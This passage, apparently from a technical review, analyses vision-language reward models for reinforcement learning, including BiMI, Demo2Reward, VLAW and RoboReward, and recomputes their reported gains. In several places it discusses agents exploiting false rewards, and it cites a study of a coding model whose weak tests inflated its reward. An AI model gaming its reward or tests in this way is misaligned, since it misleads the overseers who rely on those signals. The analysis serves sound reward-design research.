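This cutoff is fairly lenient, since 90% of true successes can pass it, though Huang and colleagues call it a "high confidence threshold". It limits false negatives to 10% but does not limit false positives, although their argument calls for limiting false positives instead. How many failures pass depends on how much their scores overlap with those of successes. On the test recordings, the ELLM- model accepted about 0.4% of mismatches in Crafter and about 9% in Minigrid, according to the earlier calculation from its precision.

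They also say that the threshold keeps false positives to a minimum, citing *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), which studies classifiers that may give several possible labels for one case. It proves that if two rules keep the same share of true cases for every label, the rule with fewer false inclusions gives shorter lists on average. A threshold on a label's true probability minimizes false inclusions, but a threshold on cosine similarity does so only if the similarity ranks cases in the same order as that probability. The scores in the earlier drawer example don't meet this condition.

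The guarantee holds only for behaviour like that in the calibration set. If those clips show expert play, the threshold may reject a beginner's clumsy successes more than 10% of the time. The guarantee is also an average over all instructions, so the misses could all fall on a few instructions that the model never recognises. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* allows a separate error level for each label, and a designer could likewise set one threshold per instruction. At α = 0.1, however, that takes at least nine matching pairs per instruction. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers had about 300 annotated training pairs for 97 instructions, or about three each.

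A designer who wants to limit false positives directly can instead set the threshold using failures, much as Zhou and colleagues used random behaviour. Huang and colleagues report results for only one value of α, so their experiments don't show whether a stricter threshold would help more or less.

### One payment per instruction

Without the mutual-information term, the reward is simply

$$r_{\text{Bi}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cosine is at least } \hat q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

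where *q̂* is the threshold. The agent receives the 1 once, and the instruction pointer moves to the next sentence straight away. Huang and colleagues call this version Bi.

In the earlier example, an agent stands beside a ladder and scores 0.25 at every step. The original loop gives it a total reward of 2.0 over eight steps and then moves the pointer. With a threshold of 0.28, Bi gives no reward and leaves the pointer in place until the agent does something that looks more like climbing. Small rewards can no longer accumulate, and once the agent has collected a false reward, it has no reason to stay where it received it.

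However, brief errors do more harm under Bi. Suppose the agent falls past the ladder and one frame scores 0.30. The original loop gives a reward of 0.30 for that frame, and the pointer stays on the sentence unless the total has reached its cap. Bi gives the full reward of 1 and advances the pointer, so the agent can no longer be rewarded for climbing the ladder properly in that episode.

The rate of false detections therefore matters a great deal. If the model wrongly accepts 9% of steps and the errors are independent, the pointer moves by mistake after about 11 steps on average, which is not much better than the eight steps of the original loop. At 0.4%, it takes about 250 steps. These figures are rough because neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to cluster, and because the mismatches in the test came from competent play.

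### Smaller rewards for frequent detections

A threshold doesn't help with a sentence that the model detects nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps detecting "climbing the ladder" while the agent is doing unrelated things. To reduce the reward for such sentences, they use mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an instruction *l* and a piece of behaviour τ, it is

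$$I(l;\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(l\mid\tau)-\log p(l)\big]$$

where *p*(*l* | τ) is the probability that this behaviour fulfils the instruction, and *p*(*l*) is how often the agent's behaviour fulfils it in general. Suppose the model gives a clip a probability of 0.9. If *p*(*l*) is 0.6, the clip contributes log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If *p*(*l*) is 0.01, it contributes about 4.5, because the detection is much more informative.

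The program estimates *p*(*l*) by counting the steps at which the score for *l* passes the threshold and dividing by the length of the run. It uses runs from the previous version of the policy because it can't calculate the frequency for an episode still in progress. In Crafter and Minigrid, each round of play consists of eight parallel games of 512 steps, or 4,096 steps in total. In the latest version of the paper, the researchers also normalise the frequencies across instructions so that they add up to 1, which makes *p*(*l*) the instruction's share of all detections.

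The last step is to remove the logarithms. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied agents whose reward model learns at the same time as they do. In one task, the agent moved a small window over a cluttered image to help a classifier recognise a digit. The agent's reward was log *q* − log *p*(*y*), where *q* is the classifier's probability for the correct digit *y*. An untrained classifier makes large mistakes, and the logarithm magnifies them when probabilities are low. If *q* should be 0.10 but is estimated as 0.01, the logarithmic reward is off by 2.3, while the plain difference *q* − *p*(*y*) is off by only 0.09. Li and colleagues therefore switched to max(*q* − *p*(*y*), 0), which made training faster and more stable in all their tasks.

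Huang and colleagues took over this form and put the yes-or-no detection in place of *q*:

$$r_{\text{BiMI}}=\max\big(\mathbf 1\{\cos\ge\hat q\}-p(l),\,0\big)$$

The bold 1 is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Detecting an instruction that accounts for 60% of all detections gives a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and detecting one that accounts for 1% gives 0.99. Without a detection, the difference is negative and the reward is 0. The logarithmic form would fail here, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

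BiMI borrows its formula from Li and colleagues, whose *p*(*y*) is fixed before the agent acts, for example at 0.1 if ten digits are equally common. In BiMI, *p*(*l*) usually rises as the agent gets better at an instruction, so the reward for a skill shrinks as the agent learns it. Li and colleagues also found that a simple right-or-wrong reward slowed learning in their tasks because it leaves out how certain the classifier is, and BiMI's detection leaves out the same information.

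A more serious weakness is that a high frequency can have two very different causes:

| | 60% of detections | 1% of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Detections are false | The model sees ladder-climbing all over the room: 0.4 | The model mistakes one unusual view for success: 0.99 |
| Detections are true | The agent drinks regularly to stay alive: 0.4 | The agent grabs a rare key: 0.99 |

The term reduces the reward for necessary drinking as much as the reward for climbing that didn't happen, and it barely reduces the reward for a rare false positive. A false detection also moves the pointer equally far whether its reward is 0.4 or 0.99.

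Normalising the frequencies causes a further problem early in training. If the reward model is perfect and a beginner agent has fulfilled only the first instruction, that instruction accounts for all detections. Its reward in the next round is therefore zero, even if the agent fulfilled it only once in 4,096 steps. A worse reward model would also produce false detections for other instructions, which would lower the first instruction's share and preserve more of its correct reward.

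The term hardly matters on a long walkthrough once the agent can complete many instructions. The shares add up to 1, so the deductions over a full pass through the list do too. An agent that fulfilled all 97 instructions would earn 96 instead of 97, while one that fulfilled all the instructions on a list of three would earn 2 instead of 3.

### Scores with and without BiMI

The agents trained for about a million frames in Crafter and Minigrid and for eight million in *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Huang and colleagues, mastering that game takes about a billion frames, so the scores reflect early learning. In the table, "cosine" means the original reward, and DEIR is the novelty bonus from the earlier comparison.

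| Task | Reward model | Cosine | Bi | BiMI | Cosine + DEIR | BiMI + DEIR | DEIR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Pixl2R | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.267 | 0.174 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | ELLM- | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.174 |
| Minigrid | Pixl2R | 12.4 | 31.2 | 37.5 | 17.3 | 57.7 | 55.5 |
| Minigrid | ELLM- | 19.4 | 29.7 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
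| Crafter | Pixl2R | 9.40 | 10.7 | 7.95 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 19.7 |
| Crafter | ELLM- | 10.8 | 11.1 | 9.42 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 19.7 |

The improvement is clearest in Minigrid. Both agents scored below plain PPO (24.9) with the cosine reward and above it with Bi, which suggests that the Bi reward helped them learn, rather than just being too rare to have an effect.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Bi made little difference to either agent. BiMI raised Pixl2R's score to 0.162, but the spread of 0.022 was larger than Pixl2R's lead over PPO, which scored 0.151. Huang and colleagues admit that the gain from BiMI was slightly below their expectations. They attribute the shortfall to BiMI's infrequent rewards, which reduce false positives but leave the agent without guidance for long stretches of play.

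BiMI on its own scored below DEIR on all three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, it was 33% below DEIR with Pixl2R and 34% below with ELLM-. The cosine reward did worse (49% and 41% below), but PPO did better (28% below). BiMI's average was lower than PPO's because of its low Crafter scores, as it beat PPO on the other two tasks.

### Recomputing the average gains

The headline figure for BiMI is an average improvement of 44.5% over the cosine reward. It is the average of a 67% gain for Pixl2R and a 22% gain for ELLM-, and each of those is itself an average over three very unequal results:

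| Reward model | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | +14% | +199% | −15% | about +67% |
| ELLM- | +4% | +74% | −12% | +22% |

The average gains come entirely from Minigrid. Without it, the averages are about −1% for Pixl2R and −4% for ELLM-. A plain average of percentages also gives large gains too much weight, because a score can rise by 200% but can't fall by more than 100%. A geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out, gives gains of 43% for Pixl2R and 16% for ELLM-.

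The ablation compares Bi with BiMI to find out what each component adds. Huang and colleagues attribute a 36.5% improvement to the binary reward, which matches the average over all six comparisons. They attribute a further 23% to mutual information once Crafter is excluded. That 23% is a difference in percentage points of the cosine reward's score. Outside Crafter, Bi scored about 50% above the cosine reward on average and BiMI about 73% above it. Relative to Bi, mutual information raised scores by about 14% on average without Crafter and about 2% with it.

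Even the 14% is uncertain. In Minigrid, mutual information raised Pixl2R's score from 31.2 to 37.5, but BiMI's score there had a spread of 7.8. ELLM-'s rise from 29.7 to 33.6 was about as large as the spread. The best-supported effect of the mutual-information term is that it hurt the agents in Crafter, where Pixl2R's score dropped from 10.7 to 7.95 and ELLM-'s from 11.1 to 9.42. Both drops were well over twice the larger of the two spreads.

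### BiMI combined with a novelty bonus

BiMI's strongest result is in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in combination with DEIR. Adding BiMI to DEIR raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267 with Pixl2R and 0.279 with ELLM-, whereas adding a cosine reward had changed almost nothing. If the scores use fractions, the increase is like mastering about 33 of the 97 instructions instead of about 22. If they use percentages, it is like mastering about five instead of between three and four.

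Huang and colleagues explain this by saying that BiMI's rare rewards act as "anchor points" that mark the places that matter, while DEIR keeps the agent exploring between them. With the cosine reward, constant false positives drew the agent away from exploring. Their reward maps partly support this explanation. BiMI's rewards are concentrated at important locations, with very few for falling off cliffs, and the agents learned to grab the first key sooner and more reliably. Any reward given only once per sentence will cover fewer places, whether or not it is accurate, so the drop in rewards for falling is better evidence than the concentration.

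The reported 65% gain from the combination is again a difference in percentage points, since the cosine reward with DEIR scored 23% above Pixl2R's baseline and BiMI with DEIR scored 88% above it. The score rose from 0.176 with the cosine reward to 0.267 with BiMI, an increase of 52%.

The other two tasks show no such benefit over DEIR alone. In Minigrid, the combined agents scored 57.7 and 56.2, with spreads of 2.1 and 6.1, against 55.5 for DEIR. These scores are far above the 17.3 that the cosine reward plus DEIR reached with Pixl2R, but an agent whose language reward had no effect would also have scored about 55.5. BiMI may therefore have helped DEIR agents in Minigrid mainly by removing the interference that the cosine reward caused.

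In Crafter, the better of the two combined agents scored 13.1, a third below DEIR's 19.7 and below PPO's 16.8. Averaged over the three tasks, BiMI with DEIR beat DEIR alone by 4% when using Pixl2R and by 9% when using ELLM-. Adding BiMI to a good novelty bonus would therefore help a lot in one of these games, make little difference in another, and hurt a lot in the third.

There is also no result for Bi with DEIR, so the gain in *Montezuma's Revenge* may come entirely from the binary reward, and mutual information may add nothing or even reduce the gain. Testing one more pair of agents would have shown whether mutual information helps.

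### Why BiMI did badly in Crafter

Huang and colleagues blame the mutual-information term for the fall from Bi to BiMI. A Crafter agent has to drink, eat and sleep repeatedly to survive, and the term cuts the reward for these actions because they are detected so often. This is the problem in the 60% column above, where necessary repetition and constant false detection look the same.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Bi already gives only one reward per instruction. After the first drink, the pointer moves on, and a second drink earns nothing unless the list contains another sentence about drinking. The term can therefore reduce only the first reward for an instruction. If drinking has 60% of the detections, an agent that gets through three sentences per episode may lose 0.6 of its first reward and a total of 0.4 from the other two. Losing that third of its language reward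 could well be enough to slow learning. If the agent got through many sentences, the loss would be too small to explain a 26% drop in Pixl2R's score.

Estimating *p*(*l*) from an agent that acts at random could test the explanation. A random agent rarely drinks on purpose, so frequent detections of drinking would point to a fault in the reward model. If the drop in Crafter disappeared with these estimates, necessary repetition would be the likely cause.

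Bi also did badly, which the mutual-information term can't explain. It scored 10.7 and 11.1, slightly better than the cosine reward but about a third below PPO. The ill-suited list of instructions is probably part of the reason. If so, surer rewards would make the agent better at following poor instructions, but not at what a high score in Crafter requires.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Bi lowered Pixl2R's score by 3.5% and raised ELLM-'s by 0.6%, both well within the spread. Huang and colleagues take Bi's gains in Crafter as a sign that reducing false positives helps in every environment, but the results for *Montezuma's Revenge* don't support this. Even in Crafter, ELLM-'s gain of 3.2% was smaller than the spread.

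### Several changes at once

Huang and colleagues presented BiMI at a workshop on planning and reinforcement learning in 2025 as a way to reduce the noise in VLM rewards. But Bi differs from the cosine reward in more than its accuracy:

| | Cosine reward | Bi |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for a reward | None in the pseudocode | Score passes the calibrated threshold |
| Size of one payment | The cosine, such as 0.25 | 1 |
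| Number of payments per sentence | One per step until they total 2.0 | One |
| Most that a sentence can pay | About 2.0 | 1 |
| When the pointer moves | When the total reaches 2.0 | At the first detection |

The researchers changed all of these together, so the 36.5% gain can't be credited to fewer false positives alone. Giving the reward only once would keep the agent from lingering at a rewarded spot even if the threshold let through as many false positives. Without such a rule, Du and colleagues' agent fell back on repeating easy goals, which is some evidence that the rule matters by itself.

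Bi's smaller rewards may also have helped. In a Minigrid task with three sentences, the cosine reward can reach about 6.0 before scaling, even with a working cap on every sentence, while completing the task earns 1. Bi can add at most 3. The task reward and any novelty bonus therefore make up a larger share of the total under Bi, whether or not the language reward is accurate.

The pointer could explain why Bi helped so much in Minigrid and not at all in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the pseudocode for the cosine reward, the last sentence has no effective cap. An agent that scores 0.25 per step spends eight steps on each sentence. It reaches the last of three sentences after 16 steps, without having touched any object, but takes 768 steps to reach the last of 97.

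Once a Minigrid agent reaches the last sentence, collecting 0.25 per step forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.95) = 5 at the discount factor of 0.95. Finishing the task is worth at most 1, so before scaling the best policy may be to avoid finishing. Bi removes this incentive. If the agents ran on the code as printed, much of the Minigrid gain may come from fixing this loophole in the original loop. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the gain to BiMI's ability to handle the noisy scores that Minigrid's abstract shapes produce. Either explanation would account for a large gain in Minigrid.

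Separating the effect of the threshold from that of rewarding each sentence only once would take a few more agents. In every run, the pointer could move according to the game's internal record, so that pointer errors don't affect the comparison. One agent would receive the raw cosine once per sentence, with no threshold. Another would receive rewards only above the threshold, but at every step until they added up to 2.0. A third would receive Bi. All three should be able to earn the same total per sentence, so that the size of the reward doesn't affect the result. If the first agent did as well as the third, the benefit would come from rewarding each sentence only once. If the second did, it would come from the threshold, which is the part of Bi that makes rewards surer.

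This comparison matters even more if the cosine agents already had a threshold, as the paper's main text implies. Bi would then have changed only the size and number of the rewards, the rule for moving the pointer, and how the researchers chose the threshold.

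## What later reward models show, and how to design for the two errors

BiMI is designed to give fewer false rewards, even if it misses more successes. Several reward models from 2026 make the same tradeoff but use success detectors instead of cosine similarity. These detectors are generative VLMs that take a recording as input and output whether the robot completed the task. Two of these projects published both error rates before and after making the detector stricter, which Huang and colleagues did not do for BiMI.

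### Demo2Reward's search for a better instruction

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* presents Demo2Reward, a method that rewrites the detector's instruction without changing the detector itself. The detector is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. It takes the instruction and five frames from an episode, and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The researchers start with a few recordings of the task done correctly: three in simulation, or ten on a physical robot. They cut each recording short at every time step and label each clip by whether the robot has finished by then, so a recording of 100 steps gives 100 labelled clips. The search then repeats these steps 100 times:

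1. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the detector misjudged.
2. The second VLM writes a new instruction.
3. The detector judges the clips again with the new instruction.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if it scores higher than the old one.

The score is

$$\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the detector rejects, and TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall. A perfect instruction scores 1.01. Removing one percentage point of false positives raises the score as much as lifting recall from 0% to 100%.

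The table shows the results for four simulated tasks. The false positive rate is the share of unfinished clips that the detector accepts.

| Task | False positive rate before | After | Recall before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can (put a can in its container) | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square (fit a square nut on a peg) | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Assemble-Nut (put a nut on a peg) | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
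| Stick-Pull (pull a box with a stick) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

In PickPlace-Can, the original instruction often led the detector to report success while the robot was still picking up the can. The new instruction requires the can to be fully seated in a compartment and the arm to have let go and stopped moving. Some of the 31.2% of successes that the detector misses with this instruction may be clips in which the can has landed but the gripper hasn't moved away yet. An agent could still earn the reward then by letting go and waiting.

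If both rates had counted equally, the new PickPlace-Can instruction would have scored 1.688, below the original's 1.739. But reducing false positives doesn't always lower recall. In Assemble-Nut, both rates improved, and in Stick-Pull the whole gain came from recognising successes that the detector had missed.

### The instruction that never gives a reward

An instruction that makes the detector answer 0 every time has a true negative rate of 1 and a recall of 0, so it scores 1.000. It beats the original instruction on three of the four tasks and ties on Stick-Pull, where the detector already rejected every clip under the original instruction.

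The researchers report that the search rarely recovers once it finds a useless instruction that never gives a reward. Under the formula, an instruction that recognised half of the successes and accepted 1% of the unfinished clips would score 0.995, so the program would discard it and keep the useless one. The researchers therefore run the search ten times, with two sizes of VLM writing the instructions, and keep the best result. The winning PickPlace-Can instruction still beat the useless one by only 0.007.

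A designer could also require a minimum recall, but the right minimum isn't obvious. A 30% minimum would have ruled out the new NutAssembly-Square instruction, which helped.

### What the agents learned

In the main experiments, the detector gave one reward at the end of each episode. On PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square, agents trained with the new instructions succeeded more often than those trained with the original ones. On four Meta-World tasks, the gain in success rate reached 40%. On a task that involved pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the agents did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

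The researchers also trained a physical robot to put a lid on a pot. Over three runs, its success rate matched that of a robot trained on the true reward. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

The same Meta-World tests included RoboCLIP, which rewards an agent for the similarity between its video and a demonstration. Agents trained with it didn't reach a meaningful success rate. Its raw score is the dot product of two vectors, not divided by their lengths. This score varied up to a thousandfold between successful videos of the same task, so a fixed cutoff would have been almost useless.

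NutAssembly-Square is the best evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The agents learned better even though recall fell to a fifth of its earlier value and the false positive rate fell by only 1.4 percentage points. But the error rates were measured on the same demonstrations that the search used to pick the instruction, so they are probably lower than they would be on new ones. Even if the reward model made no mistakes on 300 independent clips of unfinished tasks, its true false positive rate could still be 1%, and neighbouring clips from three recordings are far from independent.

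The demonstrations also contain only competent behaviour, so they give the detector examples of unfinished tasks but none of a robot putting the wrong object in the right place. Some of the instructions seem to fit incidental details of the recordings. One instruction for closing a box requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. The researchers acknowledge that the method could overfit if visual conditions change.

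False positives also may not fully explain why the nut-assembling agent described earlier earned more and more reward without ever succeeding. On the demonstrations, the detector missed 99.4% of finished clips with the original instruction. Both errors contributed to it accepting unfinished clips more often than finished ones (5.3% against 0.6%), so the agent could expect less reward for finishing.

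### A confidence threshold in VLAW

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a success detector to choose training examples for a robot. The robot's policy practised inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. The policy then learned to imitate the runs that the detector classified as successful, along with successful runs from the physical robot.

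The detector, a fine-tuned VLM with 4 billion parameters, was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no. The researchers therefore accepted a run only if the detector gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 runs that they had labelled by hand:

| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Failures rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
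| Plain yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 65% | 68% |
| Probability above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 83% | 45% |

The total number of errors hardly changed, from 15 to 14. The threshold mainly replaced false positives with false negatives, which is better in this setting because an accepted failure teaches the policy to imitate a failed attempt, while a missed success wastes some computing time. At these rates, 500 imagined runs would give about 188 good examples and 100 bad ones with the plain answer, or 125 good and 25 bad with the threshold. Generating 750 runs with the threshold would give about 188 good examples and 38 bad ones.

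After two rounds, the policy's average success rate over five kinds of task rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only the real successes gave 75.2%. Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy on runs chosen with the plain answer, so how much of the gain came from the threshold is unknown. The sample is also small, with 2 errors among 18 failures, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

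### RoboReward and the harm from both errors

*RoboReward* trained VLMs to score a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Before choosing that scale, it compared several kinds of learned reward on three simulated tasks. A learned yes-or-no reward worked much worse than a learned progress score. The true yes-or-no reward worked well, so the problem was the learned model's mistakes. Mistakes probably do more harm in a yes-or-no reward because each one changes the reward by its full range, while a progress score that is off by one level changes by a quarter of its range. BiMI's yes-or-no reward carries the same risk.

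The same simulations compared reward models' mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true scores, with the success of the agents trained on them. Lower error went with better learning, with a correlation of 0.83. But mean absolute error counts false positives and false negatives equally. Scoring a failure 5 instead of 1 adds as much error as scoring a success 1 instead of 5. The correlation is therefore evidence that accuracy matters, but it can't show which error matters more.

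The researchers then trained a physical robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Reward | Error on the benchmark | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | n/a | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | n/a | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, made both errors on the drawer task. It gave 5 out of 5 to a drawer that was still shut and 2 out of 5 to one the robot had opened.

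Larger models weren't reliably better. On the benchmark, GPT-5 had a higher error (0.811) than GPT-5 mini (0.691). In the Demo2Reward experiments, replacing the 8-billion-parameter detector with a 32-billion-parameter one brought no substantial gain and sometimes made learning worse. The general-purpose models in both comparisons date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### When a cautious reward model holds learning back

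The clearest case against strictness is the reward model of Schroeder and colleagues, which failed mostly because its rewards were too weak to learn from. The model often missed the moment when the gripper touched an object or the object changed state, so its estimate of progress stayed flat while the robot was advancing. It also gave low scores to near misses, which made the reward harder to exploit but reduced the reward for states the robot had to pass through to succeed.

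These robots had no other reward to learn from, whereas Demo2Reward's agents started with demonstrations. One of its two learning algorithms first trains an imitation policy, then at each step takes that policy's action or the agent's own, whichever has the higher estimated value. The other draws half of each training batch from demonstrations. Because these agents already have examples of success, they can learn even when the detector seldom rewards them. This fits the earlier finding that the harm from missed rewards depends on what else leads the agent to explore.

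### Choosing a threshold by cost and success rate

A designer can put this trade into numbers. Let *P* be the share of attempts that succeed, and let *C*_FP and *C*_FN be the harm done by one false positive and one false negative. The expected harm per attempt is

$$C_{FP}\,(1-P)\,\text{FPR}+C_{FN}\,P\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. The best threshold is the one that makes this smallest.

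Take VLAW's two rules and suppose that their error rates stay the same as the robot improves. Among 1,000 attempts, they would give these rewards:

| Success rate | False rewards, plain answer | False rewards, threshold | Correct rewards, plain answer | Correct rewards, threshold | Break-even cost of a false positive, in missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 440 | 110 | 7 | 5 | 0.007 |
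| 10% | 400 | 100 | 68 | 45 | 0.08 |
| 55% | 200 | 50 | 375 | 250 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 44 | 11 | 614 | 409 | 6.1 |

At a success rate of 10%, the threshold prevents 300 false rewards and loses about 23 correct ones. It is therefore the better rule if a false positive does more than about 0.08 times (23/300) as much harm as a missed success. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is better until the robot succeeds about 59% of the time, after which the plain answer is better.

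So a designer can have good reason to be strict early in training without believing that false positives are worse one for one. Failures are simply more common at that stage. Demo2Reward's weight of 0.01 on recall can be read the same way. Under the formula above, the right weight is

$$\frac{C_{FN}\,P}{C_{FP}\,(1-P)}$$

If false positives and missed successes are equally harmful, a weight of 0.01 suits a success rate of about 1%. At a success rate of 50%, the same weight would treat a false positive as 100 times as harmful as a missed success. For PickPlace-Can, the exact weight hardly matters, because the new instruction does better at any weight below 0.84. For NutAssembly-Square, it does better only if the weight is below about 0.05.

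The harm done by each type of error is harder to estimate than its rate, and it changes during training. At a success rate of 1%, the plain answer is better only if a missed success does more than 145 times the harm of a false positive. That could be true for an agent with no demonstrations and no novelty bonus, because it may have only a handful of successes to learn from. But a false positive that the agent can return to may do far more harm than one it meets by chance. A practical approach is to train a few agents briefly at two or three thresholds and compare their true success rates.

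No threshold helps if failures score higher than successes. *VLM-AR3L* tested whether CLIP could pick which of two images was closer to the goal, and on a drawer-opening task CLIP was right only 7% of the time.

### Testing on the learning agent's own behaviour

RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models on its benchmark, but agents trained with it didn't succeed consistently on any task in the Meta-World tests of *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. The researchers tried its raw scores, rescaled scores and a yes-or-no version on two of the tasks, and none worked. They suspect that a model trained on recordings of physical robots transfers poorly to simulation.

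*Robometer* (2026) counted true and false positives while robots were learning. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot moved an object other than the target bowl. The Robometer model rarely made that mistake, but it rewarded robots for opening the wrong drawer in experiments by Luo and colleagues. A reward model that does well in one scene may therefore not do well in another.

A better test uses episodes from a partly trained agent in the environment where it will learn. People or a simulator label a sample of these episodes, and the designer uses the labels to set the threshold. The sample has to include rejected episodes as well as accepted ones, because accepted episodes alone are enough to estimate precision but not recall. The designer needs new samples as the agent changes.

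### Training on near misses

Robot recordings contain too few failures, so *RoboReward* made failures out of successes in two ways. It kept some videos whole and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. It also cut videos off before the robot had finished.

With both kinds of artificial failure in its training data, the 4-billion-parameter model had a benchmark error of 0.845. The error rose to 1.075 without the shortened videos and to 1.450 without either kind. Much of the benchmark consists of failures made in the same way, which favours a model trained on them. On real robot attempts scored by people, the three errors were 0.806, 0.813 and 0.797, so the artificial failures made almost no difference. All three versions had also trained on real failures from the same source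 as those attempts, so artificial near misses seem most useful where no real failures are available.

VLAW's results with its world model support training on the robot's own failures. After training on expert runs, the model predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. Adding the policy's own runs to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20, while the number of real successes it predicted as failures rose from 2 to 4 out of 30. A world model isn't a reward model, but this one had the same optimistic bias for the same reason, a lack of failures in its training data, and adding the policy's own runs largely removed that bias.

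### Paying once and keeping another route to success

The Assemble-Nut agent that never succeeded received a reward from the detector at every step. If the detector accepts 5.3% of unfinished views, checking every step of a 100-step episode produces an average of about five false rewards, compared with about 0.05 for a single check at the end. A final check also avoids rewarding a state that looks right only briefly.

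The researchers checked once per episode mainly to save computing time, and they didn't compare the two schedules under otherwise equal conditions. Giving the reward only once limits how much reward a false positive can add, but an agent can still learn to end the episode in a falsely rewarded pose, so the detector has to be accurate at the final frame.

A strict reward alone gives the agent little guidance, so it needs something else to lead it to success. Demo2Reward used demonstrations, and a novelty bonus can help where there are none. Another option is to combine a strict reward with a softer one. *VLM-AR3L* compares the current view with an earlier one and gives +1 for progress or −1 for regress if its model is confident regardless of which view comes first, and 0 otherwise. A second model scores every view, so the agent still gets a signal when the comparison is uncertain. Agents with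 the combined reward milked a cow in Minecraft 95% of the time, against 37% with CLIP. The two methods differ in too many ways for this result to show what the confidence check contributed.

Recall also needs checking separately for each instruction, because a good average can hide a few instructions that the model never recognises.

### Checking true success during training

Success rates alone can hide a reward model's faults. When Luo and colleagues trained robots with RoboReward-8B, success rose, but the robots also had 9.7 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than robots trained on true completion. A robot can open the wrong drawer and still complete the task, so the researchers also counted every run in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by more than 20 millimetres, whatever the outcome.

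Such an audit needs labels for only a sample of episodes. If people check 50 rewarded episodes and find 10 false rewards, the share of false rewards is about 20%, give or take 11 points. That is precise enough to detect a jump to 50%, but not a slow drift.

Whether the share of false rewards grows matters as much as its size. As noted earlier, faulty code tests can inflate a language model's reward without making false positives more common, and a preregistered study suggests why. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model with either the usual tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. The usual tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower. An audit found that about half of the apparent false positives were actually wrong programs. Untrained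 models already made the same errors, so Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing mistakes and didn't teach the model to exploit the tests. Checking just 16 sample programs per task before training predicted well which tasks would produce the false rewards.

Robots may not fare as well, since Luo and colleagues' policies opened the wrong drawer more often as training went on. If an audit finds that false rewards are becoming more common while true success stalls, more training on the same reward will probably make things worse. The newly labelled failures can be used as near misses to retrain the reward model. If the audit finds successes that go unrewarded, the designer should lower the threshold or reword the instruction.
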